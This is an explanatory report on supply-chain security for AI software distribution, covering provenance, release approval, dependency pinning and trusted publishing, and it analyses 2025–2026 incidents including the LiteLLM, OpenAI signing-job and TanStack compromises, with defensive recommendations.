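# Weaknesses in provenance, release approval and dependency controls in AI software distribution

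## How AI software reaches its users and where outside code can enter

Developers distribute AI software as packages that other programs import, files of model weights, container images, editor extensions, and skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a particular job. Each of these files or sets of files is called an artifact. The publisher usually writes only part of an artifact and takes the rest from other people's projects. All of it passes through build systems and download services before it reaches a user's machine. This whole arrangement is called the software supply chain.

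Three controls bear on whether a release should be run. Provenance is a record of an artifact's source, the system that built it and the build settings. Release approval requires someone other than the person or process that started the release to approve it before it goes out. Dependency control covers the outside code that comes with the release.

### From a commit to an installed system

A hypothetical company sells a small coding agent to other firms. A Python gateway package forwards the agent's requests to commercial model providers, and a downloaded model handles work that has to stay on the customer's premises. A container image bundles the gateway and the model so that they run the same way on any server. Programmers use the agent through an editor extension.

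The gateway begins as source code in a repository, where each saved change is a commit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for grading how well a build and its provenance resist tampering. It defines source as only what people directly wrote or reviewed, and it does not trace provenance any further back.

A new commit starts the build pipeline, a set of automated jobs (often called CI/CD) that test, build and publish the software. These jobs download the gateway's dependencies, the outside code it needs to run. They also download tools that aren't part of the released software, such as test runners and security scanners, and these may run in the same environment as the pipeline's secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names one such scanner as the probable origin of the March compromise of this widely used open-source gateway.

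The finished package then goes to a registry, a public service from which people install packages, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. SLSA's *Terminology* describes a registry as a map from names, which stay the same, to exact files, which change with each version. Publishing makes the registry point the name at a new file. A publishing credential is the token, key or session that lets its holder do this, so anyone who steals one can publish code under the project's name without changing its source code. Trusted publishing replaces the stored credential with a short-lived identity token that the registry accepts from one named build pipeline.

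A company that uses another developer's model can download the weights from a model hub such as Hugging Face, along with a tokenizer (the file that defines how text is converted to numbers) and sometimes Python code for loading them. Someone may already have compressed the weights by lowering their numerical precision, which can change the model's answers even though its name stays the same.

The container image starts from a base image that another organisation maintains, and adds system libraries and graphics-card software. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, call such images opaque because their components are spread across all the layers and no single file lists them all. The extension has its own pipeline, which bundles dozens of JavaScript packages into one file and sends it to an editor marketplace.

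When a customer installs the product, the installer fetches the listed dependencies and then the dependencies of those, which are called transitive. To measure how much code this adds, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects with documented production use, including at least one for every role in an AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. Transitive resolution adds nearly four lines of code for every line in the chosen projects. A four-part product would pull in far less than the full stack, although the count leaves out the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components.

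The files may not come straight from the registry either. Many firms install through mirrors or internal proxies, and some carry files into isolated networks on removable media. Kalu and Davis (2025), in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters*, point out that a registry's own protections, such as publisher login and audit logs, do not travel with the file. A signature stays with the file and proves cryptographically that the holder of a key or identity vouched for those exact bytes. A customer can check it wherever the file came from.

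Outside code can enter at each of these steps. SLSA's list of threats pairs most of them with a case from ordinary software:

| Point on the path | How outside code gets in | Known case |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | Someone with repository access commits it | A SushiSwap contractor redirected cryptocurrency |
| Source hosting | An intruder alters the repository server | Two malicious commits to PHP |
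| Build settings | The publisher builds from something other than the stated source | The Great Suspender |
| Build platform | An implant alters each build | SolarWinds |
| Publication | A stolen credential uploads a file directly | Codecov |
| Distribution | A mirror serves a different file | A researcher ran mirrors that could have done so |
| Package selection | A user picks a lookalike name | A false Browserify package |
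| Dependencies | Any of the above, one project further back | event-stream |

### What each control answers

Provenance is information about where a release came from. In practice, it is recorded in an attestation, a signed statement about an artifact. Many projects sign through Sigstore, a public service that issues short-lived certificates tied to an identity and records each signature in a public log. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* states that an attestation identifies a package's origin but does not establish whether anyone should trust that origin. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* says that generating attestations brings no security benefit until somebody verifies them.

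Release approval covers who agreed to ship a release. This is separate from provenance, because a pipeline can produce flawless provenance for a version that no second person looked at.

Dependency controls limit and record the outside code that a piece of software brings in. The basic control is pinning, which fixes a dependency to an exact version, preferably by a hash of its contents. A lock file pins every dependency, direct and transitive. A cooldown makes the installer ignore versions newer than a set age. A bill of materials lists the components in machine-readable form, and an AI bill of materials adds models and datasets. The simplest measure is to have fewer dependencies. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on that attack reports no exposure, because LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly over the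 web and never installs the package.

A release can pass one of these checks and still fail another, as happened with Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an attacker obtained a GitHub token with excessive permissions and committed malicious code to the extension's official repository. The release process then automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. Provenance for that version would have correctly named Amazon's own repository, but nobody had to review the change and approve it for release. By luck, a syntax error stopped the code from running.

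A reviewer who reads every line of a proposed change to the gateway may still not see all the code that ends up in the build. If the gateway's dependencies are not pinned, the build can pick up a version released after the review.

### Malicious code and unreviewed code

Code is malicious if somebody wrote or altered it to do harm. It is unreviewed if nobody responsible for releasing or installing it has examined it. Most of the 11,508 packages in the reference stack are probably harmless, but hardly any firm that runs such a stack will have read them.

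A genuine release can also contain material that its publisher never meant to ship. In March 2026 Anthropic published a version of its coding tool Claude Code on npm that included the tool's internal source, around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). Anthropic called it a packaging mistake due to human error. Roy Paz of the security firm LayerX thought that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards, which Anthropic denied. If Anthropic is right, the gap was arguably worse, because the safeguards ran as intended and still let the wrong files through. In either case, users received nothing hostile.

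Faulty code can pass review. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn. The change that introduced the bug had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as automated tests.

Someone who has run malicious code has to assume that the credentials on that machine were stolen and replace them, while someone who finds unreviewed code has to decide how much examination it needs.

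### What differs for AI software

A gateway is an unusually good target for attackers. It needs working keys for every provider behind it, so one bad release can expose all those accounts at once. LiteLLM, a gateway that gives programs one interface to OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure and AWS Bedrock, had 95 million downloads in a month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026).

Some model file formats can carry code that runs on loading, even though the files look like data. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the discovery in February 2024 of about a hundred such malicious models on Hugging Face. Coding agents create a different risk because they can choose and install packages themselves, and Kalu and Davis warn that these can include compromised packages.

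Prompts and settings are harder to fit into the release path because changing them can alter what a product does without anyone building or publishing anything. On May 14, 2025, someone at xAI edited the instructions given to Grok, the company's chatbot on X, and it began raising South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. Customers could not have detected the edit by checking package signatures. xAI conceded in a statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, that the edit had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

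Claude Code had a milder version of the problem in spring 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort on March 4 and reversed the change on April 7 after users complained. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's own) asking for shorter answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The underlying API had not changed. The removal went out in a numbered release of the tool, so users could at least have seen from a version record that something had changed. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, in effect treating the prompt as code that needs approval.

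### The layered account, and whether ordinary defences are enough

Cesarano and Monperrus divide the AI supply chain into four layers: data acquisition, model training, inference, and a shared substrate of containers, build systems and monitoring on which the other layers run. In the example product, the gateway, prompts and extension belong to the inference layer, while the container and pipeline belong to the substrate. The company cannot see the data and training layers behind the model it downloads.

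Their more useful distinction cuts across the layers. Symbolic artifacts, such as scripts, container images and prompt templates, specify behaviour in a form that people can read or regenerate from source. Trained artifacts, chiefly model weights, hold behaviour in learned numbers, and nobody can work out what they will do by inspecting them. From this Cesarano and Monperrus derive four gaps:

- **Verifiability**: nobody can retrain a model and compare hashes, because two runs of the same procedure give different weights.
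- **Versioning**: no installer enforces the fit between parts that depend on each other's behaviour, such as a prompt and the model it was written for.
- **Observability**: a faulty AI component tends to give slightly worse answers where ordinary software would crash.
- **Traceability**: no complete record connects a model to all its ancestors and descendants.

The paper concludes that the mechanisms protecting traditional software, including reproducible builds and signed attestations, do not transfer to AI systems. That conclusion is too strong for most of the example product. The gateway, the container and the extension are symbolic artifacts, which the paper itself says people can compare, audit and hash-check. The substrate, which is ordinary infrastructure, makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines in the 48 chosen projects.

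The paper's handling of LiteLLM also weakens its case. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the compromise as a legitimate build system producing malicious output with valid signatures. According to LiteLLM's early findings, however, the attacker bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded directly to PyPI, the public source stayed clean, and users of the official container, which had pinned dependencies, were unaffected. Ordinary controls would therefore have mattered a great deal.

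The current SLSA specification, version 1.2, covers nondeterministic steps and artifacts with more than one parent, although it has been described as excluding both. It models a supply chain as a graph in which a build turns a set of inputs into a set of outputs, and it allows any kind of artifact, so it can represent a model merged from two others. It does not require reproducible builds, partly because some software cannot easily meet that condition. Users of many ordinary programs therefore have to trust whoever built them, just as users of models do. SLSA's weakness for tracing ancestry is that provenance lists dependencies only on a best-effort basis.

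A separate survey, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It divides the life of a language-model system into eight stages. For packaging and supply chain, it recommends signed artifacts, reproducible builds, sandboxed loaders, dependency scanning, model cards (short documents on a model's intended use and limits) and bills of materials. Apart from the model cards, a careful publisher of any software would take much the same measures.

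The claim is much stronger for model weights. If an attacker plants a hidden behaviour during training, the resulting file can still carry a valid signature and accurate provenance. An analyst can at least read the code of a suspect Python package, but can't read weights in the same way. Pinning also doesn't work when another company serves the model through an API, because the customer has no file to hash or keep.

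The Claude Code episode also supports the point about observability. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March and at first could not tell them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its standard tests reproduced the problems, even though Anthropic had made all the changes itself. A downstream customer, with no list of the changes, would have had less information to work from.

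## Keeping publishing credentials away from other code in the build

The test tools and scanners in the example company's pipeline can usually read every secret available to the job that runs them, even those they don't need. If those secrets include the token for publishing the gateway, anyone who alters one of the tools can release their own version of the gateway. LiteLLM lost its publishing token this way in March 2026, and a week later OpenAI ran a malicious package in a job that had access to a signing certificate.

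### LiteLLM's scanner

On March 19, 2026, a group called TeamPCP put a credential stealer into the GitHub Action for Trivy, a popular security scanner. (An action is a ready-made step for a GitHub workflow, which is a set of automated jobs.) In *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, the security researcher Desimone (2026) traces LiteLLM's compromise five days later to credentials the group had stolen through the scanner.

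*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three causes. Every step of the pipeline ran in one shared environment on CircleCI, a hosted build service. The credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container registries were stored in that environment as static secrets. The scanning step did not pin Trivy's version, so a compromised version could enter the pipeline without anyone at LiteLLM changing any code.

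PyPI's *Incident Report* confirms that a compromised Trivy dependency exposed an API token, although LiteLLM had at first suspected that someone had broken into a maintainer's PyPI account. The report also describes a similar attack on a second package, telnyx. LiteLLM says the bad LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, during which users downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

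Fixing any one of the three causes would probably have stopped this theft. Separating publishing credentials from other code is the most useful fix, because it doesn't require anyone to guess which tool will turn malicious next. A scanner needs to read the source code but doesn't need a publishing token.

### OpenAI's signing job

On March 31, 2026, a GitHub workflow that OpenAI used to sign its macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version (1.14.1) of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the workflow had access to the signing certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and Atlas, and to the material for notarization, Apple's check on software distributed for the Mac. Someone who stole both could have made a malicious program look like a genuine OpenAI app and distributed it without access to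 any registry.

OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow. The workflow identified an action by a floating tag, a version label that the action's owner can move to different code, instead of by a specific commit hash. It also set no minimum age for new packages, so it accepted a release that was hours old at most.

OpenAI concluded that the malicious code had probably not taken the certificate. It cited when the code ran, when the certificate entered the job, the order of the job's steps, and other mitigating factors it did not list. This suggests the malicious code ran before the certificate arrived, but OpenAI published no timings, so outsiders can't check. OpenAI still treated the certificate as compromised and replaced it, which seems right. If the order of steps did protect the certificate, a later edit to the workflow could have removed that protection without anyone noticing.

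The stated root cause also leaves out that a job with access to a signing certificate was downloading packages from a public registry at all, which looks like the larger fault.

### Finding and separating the credentials

The first step in the repair is to list every publishing credential. For the example company, these are the PyPI token, the container registry login, the editor marketplace token, any code-signing keys, and, if the company also publishes models, the model hub token.

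Credentials that can change the repository belong on the list too, since they can change the release workflow. GitHub Apps, which are integrations that act on repositories under their own identity, are easy to forget, and their private keys never expire. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security firm GitGuardian found 4,802 of these keys in public leaks and could still log in with 474 of them. The working keys belonged to 440 apps, 207 of which could write to private repositories. Most of the apps had a single installation, which suggests they were internal tools that somebody set up once and left running.

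The next step is to identify which jobs can read each credential. People tend to list the jobs that use it, which are far fewer. On GitHub, a secret can belong to an organisation, a repository, or an environment, which is a named setting that a job must declare before it can read the secrets inside. GitHub also gives every workflow run a temporary token, and OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns about runs in which that token has write permission.

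The jobs can then run in separate environments. After the attack, LiteLLM began dividing its pipeline into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, each in an isolated environment. The table applies the same split to the example gateway. This assumes that the company started with a shared environment like LiteLLM's and that its integration tests call real model providers.

| Job | Credentials it can read before separation | Credentials it can read after separation |
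|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | PyPI token, container registry logins, model-provider keys | None |
| Integration tests | PyPI token, container registry logins, model-provider keys | Provider keys made for testing, with a low spending limit |
| Security scan | PyPI token, container registry logins, model-provider keys | None beyond read access to the source |
| Publishing | PyPI token, container registry logins, model-provider keys | A PyPI token and a container registry token, both short-lived |

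After the split, a malicious scanner could copy the source code, and a malicious test tool could run up a small bill with a model provider, but neither could publish a release.

PyPI recommends that the publishing job only fetch the finished files from a separate build job and upload them. The build job needs no publishing credential, so it has no row in the table. A malicious compiler plug-in in the build job can't steal the credential, but it can still alter the package before the publishing job uploads it.

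Build tools also need to be pinned by hash, because a tag can be moved to different code. In May 2026 attackers moved every existing tag of actions-cool/issues-helper, a popular GitHub action, to a malicious commit. Workflows that referenced the action by tag ran the malicious code on their next run. Only workflows pinned to a known-good full commit hash were unaffected, according to the security firm StepSecurity, as reported in The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026).

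A hash fixes only the action's own files. If a pinned action downloads the newest version of another package when it runs, the job still gets code that nobody chose. This is presumably why OpenAI listed the missing age limit as a separate fault. A free checker called zizmor can find unpinned actions and several other workflow mistakes. LiteLLM added it after the attack, and Grafana, the monitoring company, had added it a year earlier after its own incident, according to Grafana Labs' *How to detect vulnerable GitHub Actions at scale with Zizmor* (2025).

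### How trusted publishing works

The tokens in the last row of the table are short-lived. On PyPI, trusted publishing produces them through OpenID Connect, a standard that lets one service prove an identity to another. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes the exchange, which runs as follows for a project on GitHub:

1. A maintainer registers a publisher with PyPI by naming the repository, its owner and the workflow file that may release the package. The maintainer can also name an environment.
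2. When a release starts, the job asks GitHub for an identity token. GitHub signs one that states which repository, owner and workflow the run belongs to. These statements are called claims.
3. The job sends the identity token to PyPI, which verifies GitHub's signature and compares the claims with its registered publishers.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that works for 15 minutes. It covers every project that has registered this publisher, so a workflow shared by five packages can release all five.
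5. The job uploads the files, and the token expires without anyone having to revoke it.

Short-lived publishing tokens replace stored ones, which PyPI notes an attacker can use until the owner notices and revokes them. An attacker who stole a 15-minute token from LiteLLM's scanner could not have used it the next day. Stored tokens still contribute to large attacks on npm. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* counted 1,136 malicious versions across 384 packages in the worm that began with keyv and related packages, and found that the worm typically spread to other maintainers through stolen publishing tokens.

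After a maintainer registers a trusted publisher, npm still accepts the package's old tokens until the maintainer selects a setting that disallows them, so a project that has completed the migration can still be exposed to token theft. Until September 2026, npm allowed only one trusted publisher per package, and a team with a separate workflow for prereleases needed a workaround or a long-lived token. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the end of that limit. GitHub, which owns npm, had already scheduled the older "classic" tokens for revocation in November 2025, according to its *Strengthening npm security* (2025).

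Trusted publishing works only from build services that the package registry supports. PyPI's incident report lists GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState as supported. LiteLLM ran its builds on CircleCI, which isn't on that list, and set up its trusted publisher on GitHub Actions. GitHub added CircleCI support for trusted publishing on npm in April 2026.

### What trusted publishing leaves exposed

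PyPI advises projects to treat a trusted publisher like an API token and to keep any code they wouldn't trust with such a token out of the publishing workflow. Although the token issued to the workflow is short-lived, an attacker inside the job can use it before it expires, since a release takes seconds. In May 2026, malicious code entered TanStack's release workflow through a shared build cache, took the identity token and published directly to npm (SLSA, 2026). GitHub has since stopped less trusted workflows from writing to caches that release workflows share.

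npm's documentation made this mistake easy. An edition from September 2025 assured maintainers that the tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", which TanStack's experience contradicts. Its sample workflow installed dependencies, built the package, ran the tests and published, all in a single job with permission to request the identity token. A maintainer who copied the sample got trusted publishing without the separation that it depends on.

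PyPI recommends granting that permission to a single job, because granting it to the whole workflow gives it to every job. PyPI also warns against `pull_request_target`, a trigger that can run a stranger's proposed change with the repository's privileges.

The repository is the other large exposure. On September 9, 2026, someone took over a maintainer's account for 105 minutes and released a malicious version of dforge-mcp, a package that runs as an MCP server (a connector through which AI agents use outside tools). The attacker edited three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow, and 14 minutes later rewrote the workflow to publish unattended. In effect, "push access was publish access", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated, found no flaw in GitHub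 or npm that the attacker had needed to exploit.

On June 1, 2026, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages from short-lived side branches, each carrying a counterfeit release workflow. npm accepted the packages, and the protection on the main branch was never triggered, according to BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*.

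In both cases, the publisher should be tied to a dedicated environment, and a named person should have to approve each job that uses that environment. PyPI recommends such an environment for this risk. Projects that publish by tag can also restrict who may create a release tag. Trusted publishers also need attention when a maintainer leaves, because PyPI attaches them to the project, and any that the maintainer registered keep working.

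### The npm flaw

A trusted publisher relies on the registry to recognise the right repository. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports Bloom Security's finding that npm identified a repository by its address, which is made up of the owner's name and the repository's name. GitHub also gives every owner and repository a permanent number and includes both numbers in the identity token, but npm ignored them until a package had been published from that repository once. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository before then, a stranger could claim the old address and publish the package from it.

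Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. It completed the full takeover on a package of its own. Myers said it was unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Because the flaw required a publisher that had never been used, the most affected projects were probably those that had set up trusted publishing but kept releasing with an old token.

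The risk was known before npm launched the feature in July 2025. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation had warned that account names can change hands and advised registries to look up and store each account's permanent number. His guidance, written for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), was last updated that May. According to its documentation, npm's feature implements the OpenSSF standard. PyPI stores the owner's number for GitHub projects and rejects tokens that don't match it. It has no such check for GitLab projects, so someone who takes over a deleted GitLab account's name can still pass as the old owner. Bloom found the same weakness in npm's GitLab support.

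Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says GitHub did not answer six follow-up messages sent after July 8. On October 2, GitHub announced that a new configuration would expire after 48 hours unless the project published with it, and that the first successful release would bind the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. A GitHub spokesperson told Help Net Security that the expiry "limits the risk of trusting a repository or project name that changes ownership" (*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, 2026).

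That closes most of the gap, because unused configurations previously stayed open indefinitely. GitHub did not make clear in its statement whether it had also bound older configurations already in use. Maintainers can resolve this for their own packages by checking that every listed repository is still theirs, and deleting and re-creating any entry that points to a renamed or transferred repository.

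These risks are a reason to consider publishing by hand. The OpenJS Foundation's guidance for npm maintainers ranks publishing from a maintainer's own machine, with strong two-factor login, as the most secure option today. This method has fewer hidden parts than an automated pipeline, and the foundation recommends it for security-critical libraries with a small, trusted group of maintainers. That is sound advice for a library with two maintainers and a release every few months. It suits the example company less well, because manual releases slow larger teams and a developer's laptop also runs a lot of outside code. Bloom estimates that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer machine, not counting dependencies.

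### The November 2026 campaign

Splitting the pipeline into separate jobs protects credentials from a malicious tool in the pipeline. It offers less protection against someone with a stolen GitHub token that has write access to the repository, because that person can add a workflow that reads the secrets.

From November 10, 2026, an attacker did this on a large scale in a campaign that the security firm Aikido named wfx-loot. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) reports that, by an early count, the attacker had used 4,837 compromised accounts to open pull requests (proposed changes) in 61,764 repositories, testing whether the stolen tokens could write there. About a sixth of the pull requests went to repositories that the account did not own but could reach as a collaborator or member. In more than 1,800 repositories, the malicious workflow ran and sent out secrets, including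 cloud credentials and tokens for OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Copilot. The confirmed number of these repositories soon rose to about 1,970, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*.

Aikido thinks the attacker was targeting pipeline secrets more than packages. The attacker's code still ended up in the PHP package neuronai-studio and two versions of a Go module, because those projects published new commits automatically.

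StepSecurity traced some of the stolen tokens to Fly.io, a hosting company whose GitHub App can act on behalf of users who connect their accounts. Some of the credentials used in Gheist, a smaller campaign that autumn, came from the Trivy compromise in March, as the security firm Wiz reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens*. Tokens that leaked in the spring apparently still gave access to repositories six months later.

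Since July 28, 2026, GitHub has held suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. This blocked every public Gheist run that Wiz examined, but for unclear reasons it didn't stop the wfx-loot runs in November. The hold also doesn't cover private repositories, where Wiz saw Gheist's workflows run to completion (Help Net Security, *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign*, 2026). One version of the Gheist tool also requested environment secrets, so moving a credential into an environment helps little unless the environment requires a reviewer.

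Replacing the stolen secrets did not necessarily end the attacker's access. The wfx-loot script could change an AWS role so that any AWS account could use it, and could register the compromised repository with Azure as a trusted identity. The Azure change relies on the same kind of short-lived identity token as trusted publishing. Because it uses no stored secret, rotating secrets does not remove this access, and someone has to find and delete the registration.

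### Signs of a pipeline that fails

An auditor can find most of these faults in the workflow files, the registry settings and the cloud logs. Any of the following should count against the pipeline:

- Nobody can produce a list of publishing credentials, or the list omits GitHub Apps, signing keys and publishers that former maintainers registered.
- A job that installs packages, runs tests or scans code can also read a publishing secret or request an identity token. In a GitHub workflow file, the permission to look for is `id-token: write`, especially at the top of the file, where it applies to the whole workflow.
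- The workflow calls actions by tag, or downloads the latest version of a tool.
- The registry still accepts long-lived tokens for a package that has a trusted publisher.
- A trusted publisher names a repository that the project no longer controls, or names no environment, or names one that anyone with write access can use without a reviewer.
- Someone changed what triggers the release workflow shortly before a release. CloudSEK recommends an automatic alert for this.
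- Cloud logs show a workflow signing in from a branch that nobody on the team recognises.
- The run history skips a number. The wfx-loot attacker reverted each change within a minute and then deleted the run and its logs, so a missing number was often the only trace left. A clean search for the campaign's known file and branch names proves little.

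## Producing provenance and checking it

TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web interfaces, publishes to npm through trusted publishing, and its releases carry signed provenance. On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of its packages, each with valid provenance naming TanStack's own repository and release workflow. Whether this is a failure of provenance depends on what the signature covers and what a user compares the provenance with.

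### How a build signs its provenance

Suppose the example company releases its gateway from a GitHub workflow and signs the provenance through Sigstore. The process has five steps:

1. The job computes a hash of the finished package, a short value that changes if any byte of the file changes. The provenance statement lists this hash together with the source repository, the commit, the workflow and the builder.
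2. The job asks GitHub for a signed identity token, the same kind that trusted publishing uses.
3. The job generates a new pair of keys and sends the public one, with the token, to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature and returns a certificate that ties the key to the workflow's identity for about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the statement with the private key and throws the key away, so nobody has to store or rotate it.
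5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log. The entry dates the signature, which lets anyone confirm years later that the certificate was still valid at the time. A project can also search the log for signatures in its name that it doesn't recognise.

To check a package, a user's tool hashes the downloaded file, compares the result with the statement, and verifies the signature, the certificate and the log entry. If everything matches, a job with the identity named in the certificate signed the statement for that file. The user still has to decide whether that is the right identity. SLSA describes verification as comparing a package's actual provenance with its expected provenance, so somebody has to write down the expected values beforehand.

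The identity token is the weak point because any code that obtains it while it is valid can get a certificate and sign for a file that the workflow's own steps never produced.

### The SLSA Build levels

SLSA's *Build* grades builds by how hard it is to fake or evade their provenance.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A consistent build process, and provenance that may be incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from a commit that isn't in the official repository | The publisher and anyone who handles the file later |
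| Build 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build | Every developer who can influence the pipeline |
| Build 3 | A hosted platform that stops builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build | The build platform |

According to the SLSA specification, level 1 provenance is trivial to forge. Forging it at level 2 takes a deliberate attack, but according to the specification this "may be easy to perform". Forging it at level 3 would require exploiting a vulnerability beyond the reach of most adversaries. Level 3 is meant for most software releases, although build platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

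Level 2 is still worth having because an attacker who registers an impostor package under a plausible name can't produce provenance from the genuine repository. A user who checks that the provenance names that repository will reject the impostor.

On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared, reusable workflow instead of writing its own build steps. According to SLSA, this moves the user's trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. If the example company's platform team owned that workflow, a developer on the gateway team could no longer change how the gateway is built. The company would lose most of the benefit if that developer could also edit the shared workflow.

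An SLSA level applies to a single artifact and does not cover its transitive dependencies, so a gateway built at level 3 can contain dependencies with no provenance.

### The Source Track

A build platform can correctly package a commit that nobody approved. SLSA dropped its source requirements in version 1.0 to concentrate on builds, and version 1.2 restored them as a separate Source Track with four levels. Level 1 requires the project to keep its source in a modern version control system. Level 2 adds a reliable history and provenance for changes. Level 3 requires continuous enforcement of the project's technical controls and strong evidence of that enforcement for verifiers. Level 4 requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch, according to SLSA's *Source*.

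The track produces its own attestations, which record whether branch protection was active when a commit arrived, whether the change met the review requirements, and which identities took part. A user can require these source attestations as well as build provenance.

An attack on AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing messaging interfaces, shows why both matter. Microsoft (2026) reports that in July 2026 attackers used an unsafe workflow trigger to run their own code in the project's repository. They obtained the token of the project's bot account and pushed commits to branches that publish automatically. The genuine release workflow then built those commits, so the packages had valid provenance even though their source code was unauthorised. A policy requiring evidence of review would have rejected the packages, unless the project had exempted its bot from review. Many projects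 do exempt their bots, because it is less convenient to have a bot wait for a reviewer.

Source attestations would have done much less for TanStack, whose official source was clean.

### How the TanStack attack worked

According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the attack required an unsafe trigger, a shared cache and an exposed identity token, and none of them was sufficient alone.

The attacker got in through a workflow that measured how much a proposed change would add to the size of TanStack's libraries. The workflow had to build the change to measure it, and it ran on `pull_request_target`, a trigger that can give a stranger's code the repository's privileges. The attacker opened a pull request at 10:49 UTC on May 11, and the workflow started automatically because `pull_request_target` skips maintainer approval. TanStack's ordinary test workflow didn't start because it still needed that approval.

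The measuring workflow guarded against part of the danger. It built strangers' code in a job with read-only permission, separate from the job that posted comments. But the permission setting does not govern the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded dependencies so that later runs start faster. Runs for outside pull requests under this trigger also shared their cache with workflows on the main branch. At 11:29 the attacker's code saved a poisoned set of dependencies where the release workflow would later look for them. Two minutes later the attacker reverted the pull request so that it changed no files, then closed it.

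Nearly eight hours passed before a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the poisoned cache, as it was designed to, and ran the attacker's code. Because the workflow could request an identity token for trusted publishing, the code obtained one and published directly to npm. The tests failed, so the workflow's own publishing step never ran. A second merge, about a minute after the first, started another run with the same result. Between 19:20 and 19:26, the two runs released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each.

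OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that the attacker never modified the publishing workflow, so a reviewer who compared the workflow file with the previous release's version would have found nothing wrong. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* observed that a compromised workflow can get publishing rights for every package tied to it, which is why one repository exposed so many packages.

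Running the tests in a separate job without access to the identity token would have blocked the direct upload, but a build job that restored the same cache could still have produced altered packages.

An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50. TanStack had no alert on its own releases, and it acknowledges it was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, which made the attack easy to notice. A more careful attacker could have kept publishing for hours.

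heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack has since removed the unsafe trigger, disabled its build caches and pinned all its actions to exact commits. It replaced the trigger with `workflow_run`, which GitHub recommends. That trigger also runs with privileges, so the new workflow must not execute anything that a stranger's job produced.

In June, GitHub changed its standard action for fetching source code so that it blocks code from outside copies of a repository under the most commonly exploited triggers, unless a maintainer opts out. Organisations can also forbid particular triggers. The new default apparently did not protect AsyncAPI a month later, so maintainers should still search their workflows for the old pattern.

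### The spread to Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

The malicious TanStack packages contained a worm. On each machine that installed one of the packages, the worm stole credentials, looked for other packages the victim maintained, and republished them with the same code inside. NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, reported at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions across npm and PyPI as of May 12, but warned that the count depended on the tracker and was still changing.

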